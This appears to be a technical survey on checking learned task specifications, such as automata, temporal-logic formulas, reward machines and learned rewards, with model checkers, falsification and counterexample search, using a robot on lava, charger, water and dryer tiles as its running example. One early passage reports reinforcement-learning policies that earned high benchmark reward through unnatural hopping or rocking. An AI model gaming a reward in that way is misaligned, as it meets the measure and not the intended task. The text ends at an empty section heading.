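# Checking learned task specifications with model checkers and counterexample queries

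## Learned task specifications and the properties they should satisfy

A task specification states precisely which behaviour counts as doing a task. A robot or software agent needs one in some form before it can plan, and an engineer needs one to check the plan. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves how programs and machines behave, engineers have mostly written specifications by hand. Over the past decade or so, researchers have built more and more systems that infer them from a person's demonstrations, from examples labelled good or bad, or from instructions in ordinary language.

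A learned specification can look correct and still accept behaviour that the person would reject, or reject behaviour that they would accept. It is correct if it matches the intended task, which is all the behaviour the person would accept on reflection, whether or not anyone has written it down. A semantic mismatch is a run that one accepts and the other rejects. To find mismatches, an engineer can state some requirements in formal logic, have a program search the learned specification for a violation, and ask a person whether the behaviour it finds is acceptable. The engineer can then use the answer to help repair the specification.

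### Why learn a task instead of writing it

Checking a system requires a specification to check it against. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, say it is often unrealistic to assume one exists, because writing specifications is tedious and error-prone. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) adds that flawed specifications have led to serious software failures.

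In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number attached to each step. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 expert practitioners to write a reward for a small gridworld in which an agent must keep itself fed and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote rewards that failed to encode the task, because the behaviour that maximised the reward differed from what the expert wanted. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

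Language models now also write reward code, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes their rewards as typically far better than human-written ones. That judgement rests on benchmark scores, which are a weak guide to intent. On HumanoidBench, a suite of simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. Both raters co-wrote the paper, but it also reports evidence that does not depend on their ratings. Scripted policies reached comparable scores on walking and crawling by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place.

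Demonstrating a task is easier for a person because it requires no notation. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that human apprentices can tell whether someone has done a task correctly long before they can do it well themselves. However, each demonstration shows only one acceptable run, so the learner must infer the others.

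### A robot on four kinds of tile

We use one small example throughout, adapted from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017). A robot moves over lava (l), charger (c), water (w) and dryer (d) tiles. Each letter stands for a predicate, a yes-or-no observation such as "the robot is on lava". Each step adds one letter to the robot's trace, the finite sequence of observations recorded from one run. For example, the trace "dc" means the robot crossed a dryer and then reached a charger. The run itself, as a person would see it, is called a trajectory.

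In the intended task, the agent must never touch lava, must reach a charger, and, after touching water, must not visit a charger until it has visited a dryer. The trace "wdc" (water, dryer, charger) is therefore acceptable, but "wc" is not. The trace "cw" is also acceptable because no charger follows the water.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many states, can represent such a task. It starts in a fixed state, each letter moves it to a next state, and it accepts the trace if it ends in a state marked as accepting. "Reach a charger" needs two states, "not yet" and "done". Forbidding lava adds a third, a trap that the machine cannot leave. The full intended task needs five, because the machine must track both whether the robot has charged and whether it is wet.

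Temporal logic expresses the same kind of requirement as a formula. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite traces, and its variant LTLf describes finite ones, which suits tasks that end. Its main operators are:

- G, "always": G ¬l holds if no step touches lava (¬ means "not").
- F, "eventually": F c holds if some step reaches a charger.
- X, "next": X d holds if the following step is on a dryer.
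- U, "until": ¬c U d holds if the robot reaches a dryer at some point and touches no charger before then.

A related logic, signal temporal logic (STL), describes real-valued signals, as in "the battery stays above 11 volts for the first minute". Another, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), bounds probabilities, as in "the chance of ever touching lava is at most 1%".

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) and *DeepDFA* (2026) both state that every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, which accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. Some DFAs have no equivalent LTLf formula, such as one that accepts exactly the traces with an even number of charger visits.

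Suppose a learner has produced one of two candidate specifications. Candidate A is "reach a charger and never touch lava", and candidate B is "reach a charger".

| Specification | LTLf formula | DFA states | c | dc | lc | wc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | F c | 2 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| A | F c ∧ G ¬l | 3 | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| Intended task | F c ∧ G ¬l ∧ G (w → (¬c W d)) | 5 | accept | accept | reject | reject |

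The W in the last formula is "weak until", which, unlike U, does not require the dryer ever to appear. With U instead, the formula would reject "cw".

### Tasks as numbers

A learned task can also be a numeric reward, and then its meaning depends on the surroundings. These are usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For instance, in the tile world of *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021), wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32 whatever it tries to do. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy, the rule by which the robot picks actions, is optimal if it maximises the expected total reward, with rewards k steps away multiplied by γ^k for some discount factor γ.

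Suppose that reaching a charger is worth 10 and ends the run, lava is worth −2, other tiles are worth 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.69. The trace "dc" then earns 6.9 and the lava shortcut "lc" earns 4.9, so the robot avoids lava. If the nearby charger is removed and the best safe route becomes "dddc", that route earns only 3.3, so the robot takes the lava shortcut even though the reward function is the same. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found this fault in a reward learned from demonstrations. An agent optimizing that reward avoided lava on the original map but entered it after they removed one charging tile. Someone who noticed the problem could raise the penalty, but the formula G ¬l rules out lava on every map without adjustment.

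Standard rewards are also a poor fit for this task because they depend only on the current step, which does not show whether a robot arriving at the charger is still wet. Adding the whole history to the state would supply this information, but the number of states would then grow exponentially.

A reward machine gets around this by combining an automaton with a reward. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define it as a machine that changes state as it reads events from the environment, and whose state determines which reward applies. In their simplest example, delivering coffee, the first state gives no reward and lasts until the agent picks up the coffee, and the second rewards arrival at the office. For the tiles, a machine with a "dry" and a "wet" state could give 1 for reaching a charger while dry and 0 for reaching one while wet. The reward can depend on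 anything a finite automaton can track, which excludes unbounded counts.

A reward machine depends on a labelling function that turns raw states into events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most methods for learning reward machines assume perfect labels, and that detection errors produce incorrect machines. Their method learns from noisy labels and performed about as well as baselines with handcrafted machines.

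### What demonstrations leave open

Suppose a person demonstrates the tile task twice and the robot records "c" and "dc". A, B and the intended task all accept both traces, so these demonstrations don't distinguish between them. They don't rule out absurd specifications either. Neider and Roy observe that the smallest formula consistent with positive examples alone is "true", which accepts every trace. A specification that accepts only "c" and "dc" is the opposite extreme, and it fits the data too.

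Inference methods therefore need another basis for choosing among candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy. They assume that the demonstrator satisfies the candidate specification with some probability p, and assume nothing more about how. If uniformly random actions would satisfy it with probability q, then a demonstration that satisfies it is p/q times as probable as it would be under random actions, and one that fails it is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as probable. When every demonstration satisfies the candidate, p is estimated as 1 and each demonstration multiplies the candidate's likelihood by 1/q, so the method favors candidates that random actions are unlikely to satisfy.

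If a random robot in the tile example takes one or two steps with equal probability and lands on each kind of tile equally often, then q is 11/32 for B, 9/32 for A and 8/32 for the intended task. After two demonstrations, the intended task leads B by a factor of (11/8)², about 1.9, and A by (9/8)², about 1.3. The intended task correctly ranks first, but by a small margin. The only evidence against A is that the person has not shown the trace "wc", which would make up one in nine random successes if A were the task. Two demonstrations without that trace are weak evidence.

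Likelihood alone also rewards strictness without limit. The specification that accepts only the two demonstrated traces has a q of 5/32 and outscores everything else. To counter this, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues in their 2021 paper add a preference for simple specifications. Their search looks for a specification φ that minimises

size(φ) + θ · h(φ),

where size is the length of the specification's encoding, h is the "surprise" of the demonstrations (the negative logarithm of their probability if φ were the task), and θ sets the balance. For a DFA the size depends mostly on the number of transitions from one state to another. B has one, A has three and the intended task has eleven. Suppose that each transition costs only two bits, just enough to name one of four tiles. With surprise also counted in bits and given equal weight, the person would need to provide more than ninety demonstrations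 of this sort before the intended task overtook A.

Some rival specifications would stay ahead of the intended task. "Reach a charger and touch neither lava nor water", for example, has a q of 7/32 and five transitions, so it scores better on both likelihood and size. More demonstrations would not change this unless at least one passed through water.

The published successes used demonstrations that did. In the 2021 experiments, the robot slipped into water and detoured to a dryer before heading for the charger. That detour is hard to explain under candidate A, and the search recovered the drying rule from one or two demonstrations. The 2017 experiment found the same rule among 930 candidates from five demonstrations, though the robot already had the charger and lava requirements. Shah and colleagues restrict the candidates to conjunctions of "always", "eventually" and ordering requirements,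 and use a likelihood that doubles with each requirement a demonstration satisfies. They report over 90% similarity to the true specification in a synthetic domain and in a table-setting task. Their likelihood would rank the intended task above A on "c" and "dc", but it would score a ban on water as highly as the drying rule.

No scoring rule can make up for a situation that is missing from the workspace. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that if the workspace has no lava, a learner without strong prior knowledge or other information cannot find out that the task forbids lava. In the formula, q is the same for A and B because a random robot never touches lava there either, so more demonstrations do not help the learner tell them apart.

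Examples of failure would help a great deal, since one "lc" marked unacceptable eliminates B. But Neider and Roy point out that collecting failures may be infeasible or dangerous for autonomous vehicles or medical devices. This is one attraction of learning by queries, where a person judges a trace that no machine has to carry out. The recordings may also be faulty. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) treat each recorded trace as a cluster of near-identical possibilities and require the formula to fit at least one member of each cluster, up to a set error rate. This protects against a misread sensor but does not supply situations that the demonstrator never met.

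### Verification and validation

Since several candidates fit the data, an engineer may want to test the chosen one against requirements from other sources. A stated property is a requirement, written in formal logic, that every acceptable trace should satisfy. Model checking is an exhaustive, automatic search of a finite model for behaviour that violates such a property. Given candidate B and the property G ¬l, a model checker looks for a trace that B accepts and that touches lava. It returns "lc", which is a counterexample. Safety properties require that something bad never happens, and a finite trace is always enough to show a violation of one. Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues note in *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces* that model checking these properties therefore reduces to searching for a finite counterexample.

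Verification checks whether a specification satisfies the stated properties, while validation checks whether the specification and the properties express what the person wants. Candidate A provably satisfies the two properties "never touch lava" and "reach a charger", but it also accepts "wc", which sends a wet robot onto a charger. The model checker did not catch this because its only information about the intended task is what people write down, and nobody had written down the rule about water.

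What they write down may be wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked people to translate English sentences into LTL. Students got 47% of their answers wrong in each of two rounds, after lectures and practical work on the logic. Researchers who had used or met LTL before got 28% wrong, in a fairly small sample of 58 answers. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always".

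In the tile example, that slip turns G (w → (¬c W d)) into w → (¬c W d), which constrains the robot only if its first step is on water. A specification could accept "dwc", where the robot crosses a dryer, gets wet and goes straight to the charger, and still satisfy the shortened property, so the model checker would report no violation.

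## Checking a learned automaton or formula against stated properties

Whether a stated property is right or wrong, a model checker compares it with the learned specification in the same way. It determines whether every trace that the specification accepts also satisfies the property. Write L(S) for the set of traces that specification S accepts and L(P) for the set that satisfy property P. The question is then whether

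L(S) ⊆ L(P).

L(S) and L(P) are usually infinite, so no program can go through them trace by trace. Automata reduce the problem to searching a finite graph for a trace that is in L(S) but not in L(P).

### The inclusion check

The check has five steps:

1. Translate the specification into a DFA, unless the learner already produced one.
2. Negate the property and translate the result into a second DFA, which accepts exactly the traces that violate the property.
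3. Build the product, a machine that runs both DFAs on the same trace. Each of its states is a pair, with one state from each DFA.
4. Search the product breadth-first, trying all one-letter traces before any two-letter trace. For each new state, record the previous state and the letter that led from it.
5. If the search reaches a pair in which both DFAs accept, follow the records back to the start and return the letters in order. If it runs out of new states first, the inclusion holds.

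Take the earlier check of candidate B, "reach a charger", against G ¬l, "never touch lava". B's DFA has the states "not charged" and "charged". The negated property is F l, "eventually touch lava", and its DFA has the states "no lava yet" and "lava touched". The product has four states:

| Product state | after l | after c | after w or d |
|---|---|---|---|
| not charged, no lava (start) | not charged, lava | charged, no lava | no change |
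| not charged, lava | no change | charged, lava | no change |
| charged, no lava | charged, lava | no change | no change |
| charged, lava (violation) | no change | no change | no change |

One letter takes the search to "not charged, lava" or to "charged, no lava". A charger completes the violation from the first state, and lava completes it from the second. The shortest counterexamples are therefore "lc" and "cl", and the search returns whichever it reaches first.

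Both strings matter, because someone who saw only "lc" might change B to "touch no lava before reaching a charger", or ¬l U c, which still accepts "cl". The engineer should therefore run the check again after every repair.

Candidate A, which also forbids lava, passes. The product of its three-state DFA with F l has six states. The search can reach three of them, and none combines "charged" with "lava touched". The negation of the property F c is G ¬c, "never touch a charger", so a violation would need A to accept a trace in which no charger has appeared. The search finds no such trace. If someone adds the drying rule, G (w → (¬c W d)), the same search finds the two-letter counterexample "wc".

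On finite traces, a violation of F c is a complete trace in which the robot never charges. On infinite traces, no finite prefix can show a violation, because the robot might still charge later. The model checker then has to return a loop that the system can repeat forever without charging.

A program can also run this search without building either automaton in full. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) does this with formula progression, although it compares two candidate formulas. After each letter, the program rewrites each formula into the condition that the rest of the trace must meet. For candidate A and the drying rule, the letter "w" leaves A unchanged and adds the obligation ¬c W d to the drying rule. The letter "c" then reduces A to G ¬l, which holds if the trace stops there, but makes the obligation false. The trace "w",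 "c" is therefore a counterexample, because it satisfies A and violates the drying rule.

### Feasible traces

The search above assumes that any sequence of tiles can occur. To exclude impossible sequences, an engineer can add a finite model of the environment as a third component of the product. Each product state then also records the robot's position, and the search follows only the moves available from that position.

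Suppose a run ends as soon as the robot reaches a charger, and a ring of water one tile wide surrounds the only lava. Then neither "lc" nor "cl" can happen. If the starting tile and the charger both border the ring, the shortest counterexample to B becomes "wlwc". If a wall encloses the lava completely, B passes. That result is correct for the walled map, but B could still fail on a map where the robot can reach lava.

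Roy and Huang search four standard test environments this way, including an office floor and a taxi grid, each with 62 to 154 states. A complete search returns a feasible trace if and only if one exists. They point out that sampling feasible traces at random does not give the same assurance, because it can miss a suitable trace.

The environment model can also be wrong. *UPPAAi* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes both the model and the properties for the model checker UPPAAL, and the checker's results guide revisions. The paper acknowledges that the model being checked may be inaccurate. If the map omits a corridor, for example, even an exhaustive search could miss a real violation.

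When the environment is random and the property sets an upper limit on a probability, a single trace may not prove a violation. The counterexample is then a set of traces whose combined probability exceeds the limit. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) uses counterexamples of this kind in an algorithm that learns a finite-state controller and model-checks each hypothesis against a safety requirement.

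### Learned automata and reward machines

Software engineers have model-checked learned automata for longer, but mostly automata that describe what a program does. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) and *From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (2025), which concerns security protocols, are examples. In black-box checking, a program learns an automaton by feeding inputs to a system whose code it cannot access, and a model checker then searches the automaton for violations of the stated properties. The engineer can replay any counterexample on the real system. If the system behaves as predicted, the engineer has found a bug. Otherwise, the learned automaton is wrong, and the counterexample helps to correct it.

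Such a replay cannot check a learned task specification. Running "lc" on the robot would show only that the robot can cross lava. Only the person can decide whether a trace that crosses lava should count as doing the task.

An engineer who is confident in a property can enforce it by building the product of the learned automaton with the property itself instead of its negation. The result accepts only traces that satisfy both the automaton and the property. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) does this in Minecraft with two learned automata, one for a skill and one for a constraint. In the main test, the agent had to make a diamond pickaxe, keep collecting diamonds and sleep at night. It found a diamond and kept to the constraint in all five trials. Two agents that write free-form code never did both in five trials each, even when the researchers added a runtime check for the same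 constraint. The code agents could repair a violation only when control returned to the check, and by then a long-running skill might already have continued into the night. Five trials per condition is a small sample. Chen and colleagues also note that the product is exact for the two learned automata but does not guarantee that either one captures the original instruction.

Engineers can check reward machines the same way once they decide which traces count as success. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, describe the standard construction from an LTLf formula to a DFA, and then to a machine that gives a reward of 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. To check a learned machine, an engineer can reverse this construction and treat a trace as accepted if it has earned the reward.

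The two-state machine from the tile example gives a reward of 1 for reaching a charger while dry and 0 for reaching one while wet. When checked against the drying rule, it fails on "cwc". In this trace, the robot charges while dry and receives 1, then drives through water and visits a charger while wet. The wet visit adds no reward but carries no penalty, so the total is still 1 even though the robot broke the rule.

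Recent methods for learning reward machines mostly test them against data. Parac and colleagues check whether each recorded trace's path through the machine agrees with the trace's category. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) start from a one-state machine and compare its rewards with the environment's during training. Whenever the two differ, the algorithm uses the run as a counterexample and infers a new machine. Both tests need outside evidence about which runs should be rewarded, and they cover only runs that were recorded or that the agent has tried. An inclusion check covers every trace, but it requires a stated property.

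Krug and Neider's machines read raw numbers, such as coordinates, instead of labels like "on lava". Their transitions carry conditions in linear arithmetic, and a solver can always determine whether some input satisfies such a condition. A product should therefore be possible here too, with the solver determining which pairs of conditions can hold together.

### What the check costs

The search is fast once the automata are built. It visits each product state at most once and tries each letter there, so for B and G ¬l it takes at most 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 steps. An engineer with many properties can keep the searches small by checking them one at a time. Ten properties with three-state automata could produce a combined automaton of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, but ten separate searches need products only three times the size of the specification. The answer is the same because a specification satisfies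 a conjunction exactly when it satisfies every part.

Translating a formula into a DFA can take far more computation. A DFA for "the tenth step from the end was on a charger" must record which of the last ten steps were on chargers, because any step might turn out to be the last. This requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and each further step back doubles the number. Roy and Huang give a worst case for the progression search that is doubly exponential in the combined size of the two formulas, but in practice the program builds only the pairs it reaches and stops at the first counterexample.

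The environment can be larger still. A building with twenty doors, each open or shut, has 2²⁰ configurations, just over a million, even without counting the robot's position. This growth is called state explosion. Products of learned automata have the same worst case because their sizes multiply, but many of the state pairs may be unreachable. In the diamond task, Chen and colleagues combined a skill automaton of seven states with a constraint automaton of nine, and only 17 of the 63 possible pairs were reachable.

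When the product is too large to search completely, tools limit the length of the traces they consider. A bounded search can still prove that no counterexample exists if the limit is high enough, because the shortest counterexample never visits the same product state twice and so has fewer letters than the product has states. For B and G ¬l, searching all traces of up to three letters would be enough. In practice, the limit is often much lower than the proof requires. Roy and Huang stop at 100,000 product states and, in environments, at 30 actions. They treat a comparison that reaches the 30-action limit as undecided. Neither limit changed a final result in their experiments.

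### Falsification for continuous signals

Speed, position and battery voltage can take infinitely many values, so a system that depends on them has no finite product to search. For many such systems, verification is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. Engineers often use falsification instead, which simulates the system repeatedly and tries to steer it towards a violation.

The method relies on robustness, a number that measures how far a signal is from violating an STL formula. It is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules:

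- For a comparison such as "speed ≤ 120", robustness is the margin, 120 − speed.
- For "not", it changes sign.
- For "and", it is the smaller of the two values, and for "or", the larger.
- For "always" over a time window, it is the lowest value in the window, and for "eventually", the highest.

The running example is a simulated car that must keep its speed at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. A candidate input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at about 119.6 within the window, so robustness is about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly after the window closes, which the formula allows. Full throttle throughout takes the speed to about 120.2 at 20 seconds, so robustness is −0.2 and the run is a counterexample. The search can use the first run's small positive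 robustness as a sign that it is close to a counterexample, which a pass/fail result would not show.

To check a learned STL specification φ against a property ψ, a program can look for a signal that satisfies φ and violates ψ. By the rules above, this means minimising

max(−ρ(φ), ρ(ψ)),

where ρ is robustness. Suppose φ is "come within half a metre of the charger in the first minute" and ψ is "keep the battery above 11 volts for the first minute". A run that comes within 0.2 metres while the battery dips to 10.8 volts has ρ(φ) = 0.3 and ρ(ψ) = −0.2. The maximum is −0.2, so the run is a counterexample. The formula compares metres with volts here, which does not affect the sign but can mislead the search about which runs are close to a violation, so an engineer may need to rescale the margins.

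Minimising robustness is difficult because the nested minima and maxima create local minima, where a search can settle without reaching the lowest value. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used formulas for which simulated annealing, a common randomised search, had found violations in 55% to 90% of 1,000 runs. The remaining 10% to 45% of runs missed violations that existed. The researchers deliberately chose formulas in that range, so these are not typical failure rates, but they do show that an unsuccessful search does not prove that there is no violation.

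Better search methods miss fewer violations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model propose the inputs, and gave it the signal names, the outputs of earlier simulations and the time at which the margin was smallest. It needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 specifications from a standard competition. On six, it typically found a violation with its first simulation, before it had any numerical feedback, presumably because a name like "throttle" suggests how to make a car go too fast. If this method finds no violation, one may still exist.

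### Counterexamples from the cost of a demonstration

A falsifier can also work without a property written in formal logic if the learner assumes that demonstrations are close to optimal. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes that a demonstration's cost, such as its path length, is at most (1 + δ) times the lowest cost of any acceptable trajectory. Any trajectory that costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by (1 + δ) must then break some rule of the task.

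The algorithm proposes a short formula that fits the demonstrations, then searches for a trajectory that satisfies the formula at less than this cost. If it finds one, it adds the trajectory to a set that the next formula must reject.

Suppose each step has a cost of 1, and the person demonstrates "wdc" on a map where the robot could have taken "wc". With δ = 0.2, any trajectory that costs less than 3/1.2 = 2.5 must be unacceptable. Candidate A accepts "wc", which has a cost of 2, so the algorithm rejects A without asking the person anything. With δ = 0.7, the threshold falls to about 1.8, and the algorithm keeps A. The learner can therefore eliminate fewer wrong candidates when it allows for more inefficiency.

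Chou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-jointed robot arm that had to press a faucet button, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, holding it at a safe angle after the grasp. Using two human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality and δ = 0.7, the algorithm generated three candidate formulas, taking about 30 minutes for each. The first allowed the robot to visit the button and the cup in either order, and applied the angle constraint too late. In the counterexamples, the robot saved effort by fetching the cup first or by tilting it. The second candidate corrected the angle constraint, and the third matched the true formula.

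In another test, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. From one demonstration, the algorithm returned a formula that did not require visiting the coffee machine before the goal. The most efficient route on that floor plan visited them in the right order anyway, so no more efficient trajectory could expose the missing rule. The algorithm learned the rule from a second demonstration, on a floor plan where the correct order required doubling back.

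The algorithm's guarantee assumes the search always finds a trajectory with a lower objective value if one exists. For general nonlinear systems, the implementation relies on a numerical optimiser that may not converge, so it can miss counterexamples.

### Specifications that are too strict

Every counterexample so far is a trace that the specification wrongly accepts. The inclusion check cannot find traces that the specification wrongly rejects. If L(S) ⊆ L(P), then any specification that accepts only some of the traces in L(S) also passes. Even a specification that accepts nothing passes every inclusion check, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

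The simplest remedy is a list of traces that the specification must accept. The list should include the demonstrations, but a learner has usually fitted those already, so the engineer should add others, such as "wdc". A specification that bans water altogether satisfies all three properties of the tile task but rejects this trace.

Vacuity checks can reveal some of these errors without a list. The drying rule restricts only traces that contain water, so a specification that bans water satisfies it vacuously. Kupferman and Vardi argue in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that a successful check also deserves suspicion, because the model or the property may contain a mistake and most tools give no example trace when a property holds. According to *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* by Purandare and Somenzi, Beer and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of properties,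 and Kupferman and Vardi then extended this work to more expressive properties.

A system satisfies a property vacuously if the property holds and some part of the property makes no difference to the result. *LASA* (2025) restates this definition in work on chip security properties written by language models. To test a part that occurs once, a program replaces it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the property harder to satisfy, and runs the check again. If the stricter version also passes, the part was irrelevant.

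For the drying rule, replacing the whole requirement ¬c W d with "false" gives G ¬w, "never touch water". Replacing only d with "false" gives G (w → G ¬c), "never charge after touching water". The intended task fails both, on "cw" and "wdc", and these two traces show the rule at work. Several wrong specifications pass at least one:

| Specification | The three properties | "wdc" | G ¬w | G (w → G ¬c) |
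|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended task | pass | accept | fail | fail |
| Charge, no lava, never charge after water | pass | reject | fail | pass |
| Charge, no lava, no water | pass | reject | pass | pass |
| Only "c" and "dc" | pass | reject | pass | pass |
| Nothing | pass | reject | pass | pass |

In the last two columns, "pass" is a warning sign.

A vacuity warning does not always indicate a problem. On a map without water, for example, the drying rule is bound to hold vacuously. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, mentions reports that engineers do not regard all the vacuities found in real projects as problems, and that some definitions of vacuity require computationally demanding algorithms. An engineer could therefore wait a long time for results of no interest.

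Bounded search can also produce false warnings. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) reports a case where a tool proved every property of an eight-bit counter but still marked the design as failing. The vacuity check required the counter to reach 255, which takes at least 256 cycles, and the default search depth was shorter.

Vacuity checks also miss some specifications that are far too strict. A specification that accepts only "cw" and "wdc" rejects "c", the simplest way to do the task, but it satisfies all three properties and triggers no warning because those two traces exercise every part of the drying rule. To catch this, an engineer can state a condition that is sufficient for success and run the inclusion check in the other direction, which tests whether the specification accepts every trace that meets the condition. For the tile task, reaching a charger without touching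 lava or water is sufficient, and the search returns "c" as its first counterexample.

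## Checking a learned reward through the policy it produces

An inclusion check needs a set of accepted traces, but a numeric reward only ranks traces. Accepting every trace above a reward threshold would define a set, but no single threshold works in the tile example. A threshold of 5 accepts "dc", which earns 6.9, and rejects "lc", which earns 4.9. On the map without the nearby charger, it also rejects the best safe route, "dddc", which earns 3.3. Any threshold low enough to accept "dddc" also accepts "lc".

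The engineer therefore has to choose a model of the environment, compute the policy that maximises the learned reward in that model, and check the policy.

### Bounding the probability of a violation

With a fixed policy, a Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, which consists only of states and the probability of each next state. In a windy world even a careful robot may end up on lava, so the engineer may have to accept some risk and set a limit on it. In PCTL, "the probability of entering an unsafe state within 64 steps is at most p*" is written

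P≤p* [ true U≤64 unsafe ].

The "true" means that the formula places no condition on the states before the unsafe one. In PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, a 20% limit is written as `P<=0.2 [ F<=64 "unsafe" ]`.

A program can calculate this probability by working backwards. Let x(s, k) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s within k steps. It is always 1 if s is itself unsafe. If s is safe, x(s, 0) is 0 and

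x(s, k + 1) = Σ T(s, s′) · x(s′, k),

where T(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum covers every next state s′. The policy satisfies the property if x(start, 64) ≤ p*.

Suppose the robot's route crosses three tiles directly above a strip of lava, and on each tile the wind pushes the robot down into the lava with probability 1/32. The probabilities of falling from the first, second and third tiles are 3.1%, 3.0% and 2.9%, which add up to 9.1%. If the limit is 5%, no single path proves a violation, but the two most likely paths together do, with a probability of 6.2%.

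A counterexample to a PCTL bound is a set of paths, each ending at its first unsafe state, whose probabilities sum to more than p*. To find one with as few paths as possible, a program can give each transition a length of −log T(s, s′), so that the shortest path is the most probable. It then collects paths from shortest to longest until their total probability exceeds p*.

The same check works for a neural network policy. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe how the tool COOL-MC builds the Markov chain. COOL-MC starts in the initial state, runs the policy to get an action, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this from each of them. The chain therefore leaves out states the policy never reaches.

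Many other tools check only whether a policy picks an unsafe action in a given state. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes these step-wise checks as the most mature class, but they don't cover what happens after the action. The robot above never steers towards lava, so checking each step for that action would not reveal its 9.1% risk.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations and counterexamples

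In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) use PCTL checks while learning a reward. They start from Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and looks for a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator.

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state,

R(s) = ω · f(s),

where f(s) lists the features, such as closeness to a goal, and ω is an unknown vector of weights with length at most 1. The feature expectations μ of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates on average, so its expected reward is ω · μ. If a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its expected reward is within ε of the expert's whatever the true weights are. The learner can therefore match the expert's performance without finding the right reward.

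Abbeel and Ng's algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies. In each round it chooses the weights under which the expert outscores the best candidate by the widest margin,

max over ω of min over π of ω · (μ_E − μ_π),

where μ_E comes from the demonstrations. It computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the set and repeats until the margin is at most ε.

Zhou and Li's algorithm, counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning, allows only policies that pass the PCTL check into the candidate set. It also keeps a set of counterexamples, and treats the feature expectations of each one, μ_cex, as something to avoid. The new objective is

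max over ω of min over π, π̃ and cex of ω · [ k(μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k)(μ_π̃ − μ_cex) ],

where π and π̃ are both candidates and may differ. The first term is the margin by which the expert outscores the best candidate. The second is the margin by which the worst candidate outscores the best counterexample. The weight k, between 0 and 1, sets the balance, and k = 1 leaves only imitation.

The algorithm works as follows:

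1. Put a policy that satisfies the property in the candidate set. Set k to 1 and its lower limit to 0, and learn a first policy by ordinary apprenticeship learning.
2. Model-check the newest policy.
3. If it passes and its feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, return it. If it passes but is further away, add it to the candidates, raise the lower limit to the current k, and reset k to 1.
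4. If it fails, add its counterexample to the set. If k is already within a small distance σ of the lower limit, stop and return the candidate closest to the expert. Otherwise, replace k with α · limit + (1 − α) · k.
5. Solve the objective for new weights, compute their optimal policy and go back to step 2.

Zhou and Li set α to 0.5, so each failure halves the distance between k and its lower limit. Suppose the policies for k = 1 and k = 0.5 fail, and the policy for k = 0.25 passes but isn't close enough to the expert. The lower limit then rises to 0.25 and k returns to 1. If the next policy fails, k drops to 0.625. With σ = 10⁻⁵, the search ends after about 17 failures in a row.

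Zhou and Li prove that the returned policy satisfies the property and that its feature expectations are at least as close to the expert's as those of the starting policy. The proof is short because the algorithm only returns a policy that has passed the check. It assumes that a safe starting policy is available. In a grid, staying in the first cell may be safe. Otherwise, a solver can compute the policy with the lowest risk, and if that risk exceeds p*, no policy in the model satisfies the property. In the worst case, the algorithm returns the starting policy, so the theorem does not guarantee that the robot will do anything useful.

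### What the experiments found

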